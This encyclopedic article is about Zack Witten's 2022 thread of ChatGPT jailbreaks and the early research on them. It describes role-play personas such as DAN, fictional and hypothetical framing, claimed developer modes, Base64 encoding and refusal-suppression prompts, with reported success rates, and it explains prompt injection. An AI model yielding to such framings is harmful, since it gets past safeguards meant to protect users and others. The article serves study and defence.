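# Zack Witten's December 2022 Thread of ChatGPT Jailbreaks

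## ChatGPT's launch and Witten's list

"Thread of known ChatGPT jailbreaks" is a series of posts that Zack Witten began on Twitter (now X) on 1 December 2022. The day before, the American company OpenAI had publicly released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI had trained it to refuse requests for dangerous or offensive material. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get an answer that a chatbot was trained not to give. Users were posting jailbreaks on the day ChatGPT came out, and Witten's thread was an early attempt to keep a list of them.

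### A free preview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Anyone could sign up and use it for free. The chatbot ran on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had released an earlier model of this kind, GPT-3, in 2020, but few people outside the field had tried one. In *A new AI game* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison called ChatGPT "by far the most accessible interface to this class of tool" he had seen.

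OpenAI (2022) described the release as a research preview, asked users to report problems, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credit for using its models. James Vincent reported in The Verge (*OpenAI’s new chatbot can explain code and write sitcom scripts*) that the chatbot's web page gave the purpose as getting "external feedback in order to improve our systems and make them safer". OpenAI was particularly interested in harmful outputs that might occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", but many of its first users were trying hard to cause such outputs.

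People trying to jailbreak ChatGPT faced two safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse some requests, and it also ran a moderation filter, a separate classifier that flags or blocks unsafe text going into or out of the model. OpenAI wrote that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that it expected the filter to have "some false negatives and positives for now", meaning that the filter would miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text.

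The filter also covered less than the training did. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* had introduced it as a set of classifiers that check whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. A question about how to hot-wire a car, which several people used as their test that week, fits none of those categories, so the refusal presumably had to come from the model.

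### How a model comes to refuse

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the request. When Willison asked ChatGPT for ideas for crimes, it apologised, said that crime is illegal, and suggested that he talk to a trusted friend or seek professional help. Vincent got a similar answer about napalm. Fortune (2023) reported that some months later ChatGPT was still declining to explain how to pick a lock, saying that doing so is illegal.

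No programmer had written those replies into a table of forbidden topics. They came out of a training process that OpenAI set out in its launch post:

1. OpenAI started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished its own training in early 2022.
2. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI adjusted the model to imitate them.
3. OpenAI then took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked out one of the chatbot's messages at random, and had the model produce several alternatives to it. Trainers ranked the alternatives from best to worst.
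4. From these rankings OpenAI built a reward model, a second model that scores a reply according to how well the trainers would be likely to rate it.
5. OpenAI adjusted the chatbot so that replies with high scores became more probable and replies with low scores less so. It went through several rounds of this.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, adjusts a model towards the replies human raters prefer. Safety training is the part of a model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In December 2022, Scott Alexander explained on his blog Astral Codex Ten how RLHF can be used for safety training. Testers ask the model awkward questions. It is penalised for offensive answers and rewarded for polite refusals, and each judgement changes it slightly. Alexander acknowledged that OpenAI had not published the details, so his account sketches the method rather than reporting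 what the company's trainers asked.

Trainers cannot foresee every bad request, but in Alexander's account they do not have to, because the model can "generalize". One that has learned to avoid a racist statement also becomes less likely to produce a sexist one. Alexander illustrated the limits of this with Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. By his account, Redwood had to find and penalise 6,000 bad responses to halve the rate at which the model produced them. He guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again, so that 12,000 examples would leave a quarter of the original failures and 18,000 an eighth, and the rate might never reach zero. He was extrapolating from one project with a different kind of model, and he expected OpenAI to use far more examples than Redwood had.

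Still, the guess helps show how refusals work. Training of this kind makes a refusal probable when a request resembles those the trainers dealt with, but it does not reliably remove what the model has learned about cars or napalm. OpenAI had noticed how much depended on wording. ChatGPT might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer it correctly after a slight rephrasing. OpenAI was writing about ordinary questions, but people looking for jailbreaks were in effect relying on the same weakness to get answers to forbidden ones.

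OpenAI could not simply make ChatGPT more cautious. In its discussion of factual errors, the company wrote that training the model to be more careful made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A prompt is the text a user types to a language model. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known early academic study of jailbreaks, defines a jailbreak attack using two prompts. The first, P, is one the model refuses; one of the paper's milder examples asks what tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign. The attacker submits a modified prompt, P′, to try to get an on-topic response to P. The attacker works only through the chat window and cannot see the model's internals or change the developer's standing instructions.

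Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's answer was on topic and harmful, even if it got the facts wrong. A recipe for a bath bomb did not count as an answer to a question about bombs, because it was off topic. They were measuring whether the refusal had failed and did not grade the quality of the answers, although they remarked that the answers often looked accurate. Similarly, a December 2022 screenshot of ChatGPT explaining how to steal a car shows that the safety training failed, but not whether the instructions would work.

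From the beginning, people confused jailbreaking with prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in untrusted text which an application passes to a model. Suppose a company builds a translation tool that joins its own instruction, "translate the following", to whatever text a customer sends. If a customer sends text telling the model to forget the translation and do something else, the model receives both instructions as one run of words and may well follow the customer's. *Classifying ChatGPT exploits* (2022), a collection dated 14 December, traces the problem to the model's failure to distinguish instructions about how it should behave from the text it should react to.

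Willison had been writing about prompt injection since September 2022. On 4 December, he discussed a new term, "jailbreaking", which he had seen people use for talking ChatGPT out of its refusals. He thought jailbreaking was "subtly different" from prompt injection, which targets systems that combine trusted and untrusted text. He pointed out that ChatGPT's refusals came from fine-tuning on conversations.

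Learn Prompting's *Jailbreaking*, a page in an online guide to writing prompts, instead classes jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. Willison's usage is better because the two problems need different remedies. A reliable way to distinguish trusted from untrusted text would protect the translation tool from prompt injection, but it would not prevent jailbreaks in ChatGPT, where users are entitled to type whatever they like and their whole message is an instruction.

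### The thread

Witten began his Twitter thread, a chain of posts in which an author replies to himself, at 18:15 UTC on 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's launch. This time comes from the first post's ID, 1598380220943593472, which appears in its web address. Every Twitter post's ID encodes the time it was posted. Dividing the ID by 2²² and dropping the remainder gives the number of milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010.

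The same calculation gives the dates of the jailbreaks that other people were posting. Learn Prompting includes the URLs of several, listed below in chronological order.

| Time (UTC) | Post |
|---|---|
| 30 November, 23:48 | @NickEMoran tells ChatGPT that answering is its duty |
| 1 December, 06:34 | @m1guelpf sets up a scene between two actors |
| 1 December, 12:10 | @alicemazzy poses as a superior model |
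| 1 December, 18:15 | Witten begins his thread |
| 2 December, 04:56 | @haus_cole presents the request as a research test |
| 2 December, 14:05 | @samczsun proposes a "kernel mode" |

People had already posted jailbreaks when Witten started his thread. Moran began his post, on the evening of launch day, by saying he liked "this one even more", which suggests that it was not his first. Witten did not coin the term "jailbreaking". Six hours before his thread began, @alicemazzy wrote that she had seen "a few people jailbreaking safeguards" and wanted to try it herself. The word "known" in Witten's title fits with him collecting what others had found. Colin Fraser, by contrast, started a similar thread in 2023 and called it a master thread "of ways I have discovered".

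The thread's title, author, address and hour of posting are well established, but its individual entries are not. Wei and colleagues cite it, along with eight other items, to show that jailbreaks had drawn wide attention "in online discourse and the media", but they do not describe what was on the list. Learn Prompting credits its examples to six Twitter users, none of them Witten, and Vincent's article does not name him either. It is a fair guess, but only a guess, that the list included the three jailbreaks posted before 18:15 on 1 December. None of these accounts gives the thread's length or the number of people who read it. The techniques are much better documented, because other people were also collecting them.

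### A rival collection

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected jailbreaks in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where people had long discussed the dangers of AI. The post is a series of screenshots with a line or two of commentary between them. The methods include poems, stage acting and an invented "Filter Improvement Mode". Mowshowitz also reported that telling ChatGPT the information was needed for the accuracy of a novel had not worked. He explained why he compiled the post: "No one else seems to yet have gathered them together, so here you go."

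Witten had at least begun collecting the methods when Mowshowitz supposed that nobody had. Mowshowitz's examples include a request for hot-wiring instructions, presented as a test of how language models handle controversial topics. It matches the one that Learn Prompting attributes to @haus_cole, who posted it at 04:56 UTC on 2 December. If the two are the same, Mowshowitz finished his article more than ten and a half hours after Witten started his thread. It was still the evening of 1 December in California, the day after the release, although the article's title says "release day". Wei and colleagues date the article to 2023, which must be a mistake, since by then a writer could hardly have supposed that nobody had collected the methods.

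The timestamps suggest that Witten started first, but there is no reason to think Mowshowitz was careless. He wrote "seems", and a thread a few hours old is easy to miss on Twitter. It may also have had few entries when he looked.

The two pieces differ more in purpose than in date. Witten's title describes an inventory. Mowshowitz used his examples to argue that this whole approach to safety was futile, and he stated that conclusion before giving the first one. His article is also more useful as evidence because it preserves some of the exchanges as text and sorts many of the others by method.

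### Who Witten was

Witten's background was at least partly in computational biology. AI Engineer's *Zack Witten*, a speaker's biography from a conference organiser, describes his earlier work with his brother Jacob on GRAMPA, a dataset of antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that can stop bacteria from growing. They trained neural networks to predict which peptides would work against species such as *E. coli*. Witten also examined a common problem in such research, where closely related examples appear in both the training data and the test data and make a model look better than it is. The biography then turns to Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, without stating what his job was in December 2022.

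At Anthropic he became a prompt engineer, someone who words instructions so that a model does what its user wants. According to AI Engineer, he began by helping individual customers with their prompts for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and later built general tools, including one that generates prompts. He taught a workshop on prompt engineering at AI Engineer's 2024 World's Fair. He also gave feedback on the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave and why.

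## How the techniques worked

Most of the jailbreaks that people posted in ChatGPT's first week kept the forbidden question unchanged and altered the text around it. Someone could ask how to pick a lock as part of a game, a story, an experiment or a system test. The methods fall roughly into four groups: role-play, fictional framing, hypothetical framing and claimed authority. Many prompts belong to more than one group.

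### Role-play

In a role-play prompt, the user describes a character without scruples who would not refuse, tells the model to stay in the part, and then asks the character the lock-picking question. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, described a prompt that cast ChatGPT as an evil confidant. In character, the chatbot called the user "my wicked accomplice" and answered the lock-picking question that it otherwise refused, explaining how to use the tools.

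A language model can play a part easily because it learned to write in many voices before it was trained to be an assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three open-weight models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded each model's internal activity as it answered. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the model's usual assistant. The models took on other identities more readily when the researchers pushed this activity away from that of the usual assistant. Keeping the activity within a normal range made the models more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks.

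Lu and colleagues concluded that training steers a model towards its assistant character but "only loosely tethers" it there. If this was also true of ChatGPT, role-play prompts drew it towards other characters it could already play, and its tendency to refuse belonged mainly to the assistant character. The three models they studied are newer than the first ChatGPT and none came from OpenAI, so the comparison is only suggestive.

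ChatGPT did not always stay in character. Futurism quoted a Reddit user promoting DAN, the best-known role-play prompt, who admitted that ChatGPT sometimes refused to continue as DAN if a request was "too obvious". Metz reported that the evil-confidant prompt seemed to work only occasionally on GPT-4, a newer model that OpenAI released in March 2023.

### Fictional framing

Fictional framing puts the model in the role of an author. The user might ask for a scene, a poem or a script for two actors in which an old burglar teaches an apprentice to open a lock. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* has examples of all three forms, involving more serious crimes than burglary. Willison recommended asking ChatGPT to help think up things that evil characters might do in a novel.

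Requests for harmful instructions within a story resemble requests the model should accept. A chatbot that refused to write about burglars would be a poor assistant for crime writers. ChatGPT's trainers presumably did not want to penalise every story that included a crime, so the model had to distinguish a scene about lock-picking from a lock-picking lesson presented as a scene, even though the same text can be both.

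Mentioning a novel was not enough by itself. The failed request in Mowshowitz's collection gave a novel as the reason for wanting real facts, whereas Willison's suggestion left the crimes to the characters. This difference may explain why one failed and the other worked, but two attempts by different people are weak evidence. Fiction is also an unreliable guide for someone who wants to open a real lock, because a burglar in a story only has to sound competent, and the method described may not work.

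### Hypothetical framing

In hypothetical framing, the user tells the model that nothing real depends on the answer. The user might present the lock-picking question as a thought experiment, or as a test of how language models handle awkward subjects. Willison suggested "opposites world", where the user asks what a truly good person would do in a world where good and bad are swapped.

The frame gives the request a harmless purpose, such as a test, so that refusing looks like a failure to cooperate. In Mowshowitz's hot-wiring examples, one framed as a test and the other as a thought experiment, ChatGPT gave steps that a cautious assistant would withhold. It added cautious-sounding warnings that repeated the user's own excuse, such as that the test was not to be taken seriously.

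This kind of framing worked less well once ChatGPT had already refused. Willison's game began with a plain request for crimes, and he found that this made the model "significantly harder to trick", because earlier messages serve as context for its next reply. A user who asked about locks directly and only afterwards called it a thought experiment would therefore have a harder time. Context could also help the user, because once ChatGPT had begun to play along, Willison got worse suggestions simply by asking for more.

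### Claimed authority

Some users claimed the right to change ChatGPT's rules. They posed as developers, safety researchers or a more advanced model, or announced that ChatGPT had entered a special mode, such as "Filter Improvement Mode", in which it was supposed to answer everything. They then presented a question, such as one about locks, as part of maintaining the system.

Announcing a made-up mode changed the text that the model had to continue. In a conversation where an engineer has just put a machine into test mode, the most likely next line is the machine doing what the engineer asks. Typing the mode's name could not turn off the moderation filter or undo the effects of the model's training.

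The bluff did not always work. Mowshowitz noted that Alice Maz, one of the users who posed as a superior model, had failed to get help with overthrowing a government. A model can also respond to a claim of authority by flatly denying that it has the claimed mode.

### Answering at one remove

In all four families, the model answers in a role, as a character, an author, or the subject of a test. The instructions for opening the lock could be the same in every case, but the frame changes who is supposedly giving them and why.

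The frames were easy to combine. One prompt in Mowshowitz's collection presents the user as someone working to make language models safe, asks for examples of bad output, and then asks what an unrestricted model might reply. In one paragraph, the user claims authority, sets up a hypothetical and gives the model a part to play. A developer cannot simply ban these frames, because novelists, teachers and real safety researchers use them every day.

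### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks, the first of which they called "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make the first two aims conflict with the third.

One of the researchers' methods tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction is harmless, so the model follows it. The model is then less likely to refuse, because in the text it learned from, people who have just agreed enthusiastically seldom do. On GPT-4, this method succeeded with 22% of requests. When the researchers replaced the agreement with a plain greeting, the figure fell to 6%, close to the 3% for requests with no jailbreak. Another method, which banned apologies and other common elements of a refusal, succeeded 25% of the time. It never succeeded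 when the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies. These comparisons are the paper's best evidence for competing objectives, because the prompts in each pair are nearly identical.

The second cause is "mismatched generalization". A model learns to predict text from an enormous variety of writing, but its safety training covers fewer kinds of input, so it may understand a request in a form in which it hasn't been taught to refuse. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could read questions in Base64, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of them when both question and answer were encoded. Unusual languages and output formats can cause similar problems.

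Wei and colleagues explain role-play as a case of competing objectives. A DAN prompt gives the model dense instructions for playing the character and asks it to start replies with the character's name, which makes a refusal in the assistant's voice less likely. The same explanation fits claimed authority, where the supposed developer issues new instructions, and most hypothetical framing, where helping with the test conflicts with refusing the question.

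Fictional framing probably works through both causes. Short stories are familiar material, so a request for a burglary scene mainly creates a conflict between following instructions and refusing. A lock-picking guide in rhyme, or in the baby talk that some users tried that week, is more likely to fall outside what the safety training covered. Wei and colleagues did not test these forms. Their "poems" method asked for verse about harmless subjects alongside the forbidden answer in prose.

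### Thirty methods against three models

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, counting the plain request as one, on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, including one about hot-wiring a car. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and they adapted the other half from Anthropic's red teaming (deliberate attempts to expose a system's weaknesses). The companies had used examples like these to guide their safety training, so the models should have been well prepared.

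The researchers labelled the answers by hand. The table shows the share of the 32 requests for which each method got a harmful, on-topic answer, so each request accounts for about three percentage points.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM (role-play) | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer Mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer Mode with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
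| Evil Confidant (role-play) | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 question and answer | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Five techniques combined | 3% | 94% | 81% |
| At least one method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AIM, the two Developer Mode prompts and Evil Confidant came from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared and voted on prompts. AIM tells the model to play an immoral character and label the replies with the character's name. It almost always worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closest of the three models to the original ChatGPT, but did not work on Claude.

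Claude's results on role-play prompts make it look more resistant to jailbreaks than it was. Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and under these prompts it refused even a harmless question about what to call a mythical horse with a horn. It had apparently learned to reject the role-play prompts themselves, whatever the request. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack scored zero on Claude, although their own results show one Developer Mode prompt succeeding with three requests. Other methods did far better, and at least one of them worked for each of the 32 requests.

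GPT-3.5 Turbo had the opposite pattern. Role-play easily jailbroke it, but Base64 prompts almost never worked because the model usually couldn't read them. GPT-4 could read Base64, which made it more vulnerable to these prompts than GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was also more vulnerable to the combined prompts, which used Base64 too.

To check that the methods were not tuned to the 32 requests, the researchers tried the three strongest on 317 others, which they did not look at until they had collected the data. GPT-4 wrote these requests, and the researchers kept only those that both GPT-4 and Claude refused without a jailbreak. AIM worked for 86% of them on GPT-4 and none on Claude. At least one of the three methods worked for 96% on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

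Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem. OpenAI's published training method for an earlier model, InstructGPT, penalised it for moving too far from its original predictions, so even safety training involved balancing safety against predicting text. Larger models also understand more kinds of input, each of which needs safeguards. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot read Base64, for instance, cannot flag a dangerous question written in it. These results strongly support the claim that safety training left gaps in coverage. The claim about the training method is less secure, because neither company let outsiders examine how it had trained the models.

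### What people were posting by spring 2023

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) sorts 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat into ten patterns. Three of the researchers started with a list of eight patterns from Learn Prompting and sorted the prompts independently before agreeing on the final ten.

They grouped the ten patterns into three types:

- *Pretending* changes the setting but keeps the question. Role-play belongs here, and so do imaginary research experiments.
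- *Attention shifting* gives the model a different task, such as continuing a text, translating it or working out what a program would print.
- *Privilege escalation* claims a higher level of access. Superior models and special modes belong here.

Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts (97%), privilege escalation in 18% and attention shifting in 6%. The figures add up to more than 100% because some prompts combined types. Liu and colleagues thought pretending was popular because it takes little skill, whereas a prompt built around translation or programming requires some knowledge of the subject. The sample came from a single site that collected jailbreaks, so it reflects what enthusiasts were sharing by April 2023 rather than the mix in Witten's thread.

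The researchers wrote five questions for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They asked each question with every jailbreak prompt five times on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries. The jailbreaks succeeded in 87.2% of attempts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.6% on GPT-4. (The paper's text attributes the higher figure to GPT-4, but its tables attribute it to GPT-3.5 Turbo.) Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 gave prohibited answers 29% of the time.

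All these averages are too high because they include two uses, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, for which the models answered every question with or without a jailbreak. When those two of the eight uses are excluded, GPT-4's rates fall to about 66% with a jailbreak and 5% without one, so the jailbreak made a larger difference than the published averages suggest.

The rankings of individual patterns are less reliable. Prompts that asked the model to simulate being jailbroken had the highest success rate, 93.5%, but that figure comes from 400 attempts using at most two prompts. Ordinary character role-play, tested with far more prompts, succeeded 87.4% of the time. Hiding the question inside a computer program had the lowest success rate, 69%. ChatGPT sometimes explained the program instead of answering the question.

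### Inside the models

Liu and colleagues suggested that a jailbreak works because ChatGPT believes its answer is only for the imaginary experiment, not for real-world use. They could observe only the model's answers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of two small open models, and its findings make that explanation doubtful, at least for role-play.

Researchers compared each model's internal activity on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and extracted two signals, one for recognising harm and one for refusing. A plain harmful request activated both. Successful DAN prompts activated the harm signal but suppressed the refusal signal, so the model detected the harm and answered anyway. Prompts that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both signals. Role-play therefore looks like competing objectives, while disguised code looks more like mismatched generalization.

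Under DAN, both signals came back strongly while the model was writing its answer, but by then it was already committed to answering. Chua and colleagues trained the models so that the two signals would rise together, and the average success rate of attacks fell by more than three quarters. This gives some support to their explanation, but the training also included direct practice in refusing, which could account for some of the improvement.

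Claimed authority raises the problem of how a model identifies who wrote a piece of text. Labels are meant to separate the developer's instructions from the user's messages and from outside material such as web pages. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models often infer a passage's source from its style or stated source, even when the label contradicts it. In 1,000 attempts to hijack a model through a web page, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the hidden text registered least like a user's message and 70% when it registered most like one. A false statement about who had written the text could be enough to change which source the model attributed it to.

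A ChatGPT user posing as a developer was attempting the same kind of impersonation. But Ye and colleagues point out that chat jailbreaks are a broader category than the attacks they studied. A short story about a burglar, for example, doesn't impersonate anyone with authority over the model. The labels also sometimes make a difference. Wei and colleagues found that the Evil Confidant instructions never worked on GPT-4 when sent as a user's message, but succeeded with 53% of the requests when put in the place reserved for the developer's instructions.

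## How the jailbreaks spread and what people said they showed

The first jailbreaks spread mostly as screenshots. Roose (2022) reported in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* that more than a million people signed up for ChatGPT in five days, and that hundreds of images of their conversations went viral on Twitter. Within about a week, journalists had described all four families of techniques to readers who might never have used ChatGPT.

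### The first week's coverage

Vice focused on fictional framing. One prompt asked ChatGPT to write a conversation in which a villain asks a superintelligent AI how to shoplift. The framing alone was not enough, because ChatGPT gave the fictional AI its own restraints, and it refused in much the same words ChatGPT would have used. When a second prompt specified an AI with no moral restraints, the dialogue included a detailed list of tips, followed by a reminder that shoplifting is a crime.

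In The Verge, Vincent mentioned two tricks. Users had ChatGPT pretend to be a film character, or had it write a script about how AI models shouldn't respond to dangerous questions. The script would include the forbidden answer as an example of what to avoid. Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, listed three more: calling the request a thought experiment, asking for a scene from a play, and telling the chatbot to disable its own safety features.

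None of the three articles mentions Witten in its text. They covered the kinds of exploit people were posting when he began his list, but there is no sign that the reporters used it. They could have seen the original posts, and Vice took one of its examples from OpenAI's server on Discord, a chat service.

The journalists already disagreed about what the jailbreaks meant. Vice concluded that there was no "bulletproof" way to prevent harmful uses of such a model. Roose expected future releases would "almost certainly close these loopholes". Vincent connected the jailbreaks to the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to act exactly as people want.

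### DAN and the collections of 2023

The best-known jailbreak, DAN, came from Reddit later in December. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) traced it to a 22-year-old college student named Walker, who posted as "walkerspider". He had been reading a forum where users showed each other how to make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". His character was an AI that had escaped its rules and could "do anything now".

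Walker's post rose to the top of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, but few people outside it noticed at first. When the prompt stopped working reliably, other users reworded it and numbered the new versions like software. DAN 5.0, which went viral in February 2023, turned the role-play into a game in which ChatGPT started with 35 tokens, lost some whenever it slipped out of character, and would supposedly cease to exist at zero. Users could not carry out the threat. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that the model was only producing the most likely next words, and in most writing a character threatened with death gives in.

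Walker told the Post that he wanted to show the restrictions "aren't necessarily that strict" and to let ChatGPT be its "real self". DAN supported the first claim, but it is doubtful that DAN was ChatGPT's real self. DAN said that the CIA had killed President Kennedy and gave the exact minute in 2045 when AI would escape human control. ChatGPT had no secret knowledge of either matter. A reckless, all-knowing character would be expected to say such things, so DAN was another role for the model to play rather than a real self beneath its usual one.

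Colin Fraser's "master thread" appeared on Twitter three months after Witten's, on 1 March 2023 according to the ID of its first post. By then the subject had widened, and Fraser's title refers to ways to make ChatGPT produce bigotry, web addresses and personal information.

Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, started Jailbreak Chat early in 2023. Metz reported that Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own, and that visitors voted on how well each one worked. Albert also started a newsletter, which had several thousand followers by April. He joined Anthropic after graduating, and Witten also went to work there. AI Engineer's *Alex Albert* dates Albert's arrival to June 2023 and describes him as the company's first prompt engineer.

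Voting on Jailbreak Chat made it easy for researchers to find the most popular prompts and test them on many questions, but it also hid failures. Failures were hard to see on Twitter too, since people had little reason to post screenshots of refusals. One LessWrong user remarked that pressing the "try again" button was often enough to get an answer, so the model could refuse a prompt and then comply with the same one. A screenshot therefore shows that the model answered at least once, but not how many attempts it took.

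Researchers soon cited these informal sources in academic papers. Wei and colleagues cite Witten's and Fraser's threads, Walker's post, Jailbreak Chat and Mowshowitz's collection, and describe the attacks as "discovered and shared in a decentralized manner". They published more cautiously than the thread writers, telling OpenAI and Anthropic about their preliminary results and leaving out the exact prompts for their strongest attacks.

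The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, also lists all the jailbreaks as one incident, number 420, titled *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*. The incident has 11 reports attached, including the Post's article about DAN.

### Had OpenAI expected this?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thought the jailbreaks had caught OpenAI unprepared. He wrote that the company probably believed it was trying hard, but that it had nobody on staff who was really creative at breaking things, let alone "as creative as the combined internet", so ChatGPT had lasted about a day before people jailbroke it.

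LessWrong users argued about Yudkowsky's remark in the comments on Mowshowitz's collection. In the most detailed reply, one critic wrote that Yudkowsky misunderstood how such companies work. The critic argued that jailbreaks were easy to find and that OpenAI had warned at launch that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. In the critic's view, OpenAI lacked a working method of preventing jailbreaks, and having more people who were good at finding them would not have produced one.

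The critic, who did not generally defend OpenAI's safety record, thought AI companies were on course to run a large risk of catastrophe. The worry was that they would stop listening to people who underestimated what the companies already knew.

Another user cited a study that Anthropic had published a few months before ChatGPT came out. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. The workers produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with four levels of protection ranging from almost none to RLHF. At each turn, they picked the more harmful of two possible answers, and Anthropic used those choices to train its safeguards. Among the RLHF models, the larger ones were harder to attack.

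Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a kind of attack that the crowdworkers had missed. They could make the RLHF model produce offensive material by asking it to play a malevolent character. In one case they told it to enter a mode named after 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse, and it did. Ganguli and colleagues called these "roleplay attacks" and acknowledged that the data they were releasing contained none. The 4chan example closely resembles the special modes that ChatGPT users invented that December.

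The user who cited the paper took it as a warning about private testing, because hundreds of paid workers had failed to find a technique that the public would discover within 24 hours of a release. Someone replied that the same passage showed internal testing was adequate for finding role-play attacks, since Anthropic had found them with a little informal testing, and that OpenAI was probably in the same position.

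The second reading is better supported. The paper shows that people at one AI company knew about role-play attacks before ChatGPT's launch. The crowdworkers' failure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a large paid crowd is a poor substitute for people competing to be funny on Twitter. About half of the workers' attacks targeted a single model without RLHF, because Anthropic needed the data for training, and only 3,081 targeted the largest RLHF model. Anthropic paid by the task, so some workers saved time by reusing a template that asked for one insult after another.

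Still, Anthropic's knowledge is only indirect evidence about OpenAI. Yudkowsky had another reason to think OpenAI had been surprised. ChatGPT often said it lacked abilities that it showed when asked a slightly different question, and he supposed that its trainers had believed these denials. In response, his critic tested whether ChatGPT would say it could generate random numbers, and it said it couldn't about 80% of the time. It is hard to imagine OpenAI deliberately teaching it that answer. More likely, the trainers had written a few sample replies about real limits, such as being unable to browse the internet, and the model had extended the pattern to things it could do. Yudkowsky accepted that OpenAI had probably not trained the denials in such detail.

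The website's design also suggests that OpenAI expected some failures. Another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT sometimes marked a question in red as illegitimate, answered it anyway, and offered a button for reporting a mistake.

Yudkowsky's more lasting complaint was that nobody outside OpenAI could check what it had expected. He suggested that companies write down their predictions before a release, in enough detail that the outcome could prove them wrong. He also suggested they could publish hashes of the worst attacks they knew of. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it produces the same code. If Twitter users found the same attacks, OpenAI could release the originals to prove it had found them first.

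OpenAI did nothing of the kind, so its warning at launch is the main evidence of what it expected. The warning shows that the company knew harmful answers were possible, but it is too vague to show whether the company foresaw how easily users would get them. Metz reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason for releasing its models. That is consistent with a plan to learn from jailbreaks, though he wrote it months after the launch.

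### Whether anyone could fix it

Yudkowsky also concluded that it is harder to train a capability out of a neural network than to train it in. To predict text from the internet, a model has to learn complicated, general skills that it uses in many places. If developers then penalise it for using one of those skills on certain questions, training may add a narrow rule against using the skill there, because that is simpler than removing it. Another commenter added that a request for a poem about hot-wiring a car might never trigger the rule, and that a person trying many approaches will eventually find a way around it.

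Yudkowsky presented this as a hypothesis and said nobody could see inside the models well enough to check it. Kevin Liu, a start-up founder who had got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions, similarly told The Washington Post that many safeguards felt "a little tacked-on" to systems that kept their hazardous capabilities.

An accurate answer to a jailbreak shows that the knowledge survived safety training, but not that removing it would be harder than teaching it. OpenAI had been training ChatGPT to refuse, which is a different task from making it forget. A fair comparison would need an attempt to remove the knowledge, or a model that had never seen the dangerous material.

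Willison asked whether the workarounds could be fixed and wrote, "My intuition at the moment is that they cannot." OpenAI had clearly worked hard on the problem, but anyone with some imagination could get past its safeguards. He thought this was because language models only predict words and have no real conception of what they are talking about, so nobody can teach them never to list crimes.

The argument depends largely on the word "never". A system that learns probabilities from examples comes with no guarantee, and the jailbreaks are good evidence that ChatGPT had none. But ChatGPT also produced its refusals by predicting words, and better training could make them far more reliable, though not certain. Willison's claim about understanding adds little, because people who understand what they are saying can also be talked into things.

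Some LessWrong commenters were more hopeful. One expected that making a model resist jailbreaks well enough for practical purposes would be easier than stopping it from inventing facts. They thought the main obstacle was the supply of strong attacks to train against, which are expensive to produce. On that view, the people posting jailbreaks that week were giving OpenAI free attacks that it would otherwise have had to buy.

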